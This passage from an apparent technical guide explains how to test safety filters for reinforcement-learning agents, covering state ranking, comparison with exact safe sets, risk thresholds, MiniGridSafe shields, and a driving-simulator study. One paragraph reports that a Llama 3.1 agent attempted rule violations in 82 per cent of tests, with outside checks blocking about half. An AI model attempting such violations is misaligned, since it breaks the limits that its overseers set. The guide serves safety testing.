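The Ledge and the Crossing both score 1, because each has a safe action and a fatal one. The Ramp scores 0, because the choice of action there makes no difference. The ranking doesn't count the safe actions, so the designer still has to use the safe action sets to identify the Crossing.

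Their program checks which action the agent would choose in each of the highest-ranked states and fixes those choices in the model. It then calculates the best and worst possible outcomes, allowing any action in the untested states. The state passes if the worst case meets the safety requirement and fails if even the best case does not. Otherwise, the program ranks the states again and continues.

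In a grid world with 196 states, 33 queries were enough to classify every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing states at random required querying almost all of them. In a drone task with 25,517 states, the method found 775 states in which a policy for strong wind behaved unsafely even though a safe choice existed. A designer can test an agent and its filter together this way if both are deterministic, but the results are only as reliable as the model.

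Starting test runs directly in a rare state helps because ordinary runs may never reach it. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the Crossing, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 1,000 runs will. When a simulator can't start in a chosen state, the designer can replay a recorded sequence of actions that leads there and then let the agent take over, as in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022). That method also starts tests from states slightly before and after the critical one.

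Comparing pairs of states directly tests whether a restriction depends on the state. For the maze filters, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter using the planner's own summary got no pair right. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter with the separate safety summary got 86 per cent of the pairs right.

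### Comparing the filter with an exact solution

On a small model, the designer can compute the true safe set and check the filter against it state by state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) summarises the agreement as a single number:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of states in both the predicted and the true safe set}}{\text{number of states in at least one of them}}$$

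Both kinds of error lower this number. The robot's true safe set, leaving out the Goal, is the Ledge and the Crossing. The overcautious filter in effect treats the Crossing as unsafe and scores 1/2. The one-step filter treats the Ramp as safe and scores 2/3. One training method in the paper predicted no safe states for a drone or for a cart balancing a pole, so it scored 0 on both even though it never classified an unsafe state as safe.

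The single number doesn't show which error is responsible, so the designer should also count each kind of error separately. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) does this for a simulated car. Earlier methods misclassified some states inside dead ends as safe, while the paper's own method left some safe states out of its safe set.

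The exact solution for a ten-dimensional quadrotor was infeasible to compute, so the paper counted a state as safe if at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle. This test can miss safe states, so a filter may still be right when it treats a state as safe and the test does not.

An exact solution can also help to show where a filter's errors come from. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compared an exact solution with two learned filters, one using images and the other using the true state. Both filters were trained with the same method, so any extra errors in the image-based filter came from its learned model of the world.

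### Varying the threshold

Many filters estimate the risk of an action and block the action if the risk exceeds a threshold. Testing several thresholds shows how much safety improves with each additional blocked action.

The target for accepted hazards can also change which filter looks better. When the maze filters could accept at most 2 per cent of hazards, the one using the planner's own summary refused 30 per cent of safe actions, and the one using the separate summary refused 16 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, they refused 67 and 28 per cent. At 20 per cent, both refused about 4 per cent.

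MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds released with *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* in June 2026, makes such comparisons easy to run. One command translates a grid world into a formal model. The software then computes the risk of every action in every state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A wrapper around the environment masks each action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action's risk exceeds it, the wrapper allows the least risky ones. The software stores the risks, so changing the threshold doesn't require analyzing the model again.

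The "slippery cliff" world is the lava example from the background section. The agent earns 1 at the goal, loses 1 for a fall, and has a 10 per cent chance of slipping on certain tiles. In the second world, an adversary patrols the grid. The agent earns 1 at the goal, loses 1 if the adversary catches it, and loses 0.01 for each step. The table describes the paper's plots, which show averages over five training runs.

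| World | Risk threshold | Reward | Safety in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery cliff | no shield | reasonable in the end | falls continued throughout |
| Slippery cliff | 0.01 | high from early on | few falls |
| Slippery cliff | 0.001 | high from early on | few falls |
| Adversary | no shield | stayed low | captures kept increasing |
| Adversary | 0 | reached the goal quickly | consistently avoided capture |

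Both thresholds worked well on the cliff, but a drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows where a shield starts to block too much. With a threshold of 0, the drone had to fly all the way round a building. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it take a shorter route between buildings. It then learned faster and earned more reward in the end than with a threshold of 0 or no shield, although it crashed more often in training than with a threshold of 0.

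MiniGridSafe generates the model from the environment, so the two always match. Its tests therefore can't show what happens when a model leaves out something that occurs in reality.

Changing the threshold also can't fix a filter that ranks actions wrongly. The one-step filter gives turning at the Ledge a risk of 0, the same as waiting, so any threshold that blocks one also blocks the other. Raising the threshold can fix the overcautious filter if that filter rates going fast at the Crossing as less risky than every fatal action.

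### Switching the filter off in simulation

A filter can hide what the agent is trying to do. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the language model Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82 per cent, but only 41 per cent took effect because outside checks blocked the rest. Recording the actions the agent proposes reveals such attempts. Switching the filter off shows what they would lead to and whether the agent can cope without the filter, which the masked Craftax agents could not.

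Running the agent on from the point of an intervention also helps to identify unnecessary ones. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which filters the text of language models, calls an intervention unnecessary if the output would have been safe anyway. Its filter steps in when the probability of a safe result falls below a threshold c. If that probability is exact and starts at V₀, a result called Ville's inequality limits the share of safe runs that the filter disturbs:

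$$P(\text{filter intervenes} \mid \text{run would have ended safely}) \le \frac{c}{V_0}$$

If an agent is safe in 90 per cent of runs, a threshold of 0.3 leads to intervention in at most a third of the safe runs. An intervention can be right even if the run would have ended safely without it. For example, a car that overtakes on a blind bend may meet nobody, but the move is still dangerous. The designer should therefore repeat the simulation many times from the same point to see how often the action causes harm.

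### From symptoms to remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few failures, but the agent hardly moves | The filter blocks safe actions, or the task itself requires too much risk | Compare with the best safe return on a small model, then refine the model or improve the fallback |
| Failures just after an intervention | The filter blocks the only safe action, or the fallback is unsafe | Test the states with one safe action, and keep the agent out of them until the fault is fixed |
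| Failures with no intervention beforehand | The look-ahead is too short, or the model leaves something out | Compute dead ends backwards from failure and add the missing events |
| Good average, poor result for one hazard | The filter's input doesn't show that hazard | Add a sensor or retrain the part that interprets the images |
| No threshold gives acceptable results | The risk estimates don't separate safe from unsafe actions | Improve the estimates instead of the threshold |
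| Many more failures with the filter off | The agent depends on the filter | Keep the filter on, and prepare for its failure |

### When the agent is a person

If a filter corrects a human driver, the designer also has to ask how the corrections feel. *Safety with Agency* (April 2025) tested this with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. The new filter made the smallest change to the driver's steering, throttle and brake that satisfied

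$$Q(x,u) \ge 0.7\,V(x)$$

where V(x) is the learned safety margin in state x and Q(x, u) is the margin after action u. If the margin is 25, for example, the action must leave at least 17.5. The comparison filter, a "last-resort" design, used the same learned margin but did nothing until it reached zero, and then took over completely.

Twenty-nine people drove with the new filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. Everyone drove unassisted for five minutes, then in their assigned condition for ten, and unassisted again for five. Before the ten-minute session, the researchers told all the drivers only that they might receive help, so that expecting help would affect every group.

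Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer failures than drivers with the last-resort filter, but that difference could have been due to chance. The differences in collisions with the other car could also have been due to chance.

The new filter was more intrusive by intervention rate, at 30.3 per cent of the driving time against 19.7 per cent for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the controls was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305. Its drivers reported a significantly stronger sense of control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of unassisted drivers, although a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

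The learned margin was not accurate enough to use on its own. When the researchers searched all possible actions for the closest one that met the condition, safety was unsatisfactory, so they searched only between the driver's action and the fallback policy's action.

The final session tested whether drivers had come to rely on the help. Average lap times got worse in both assisted groups once the filter was off, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, and ten minutes of assistance is too little to show how months of it would affect a driver's skill.
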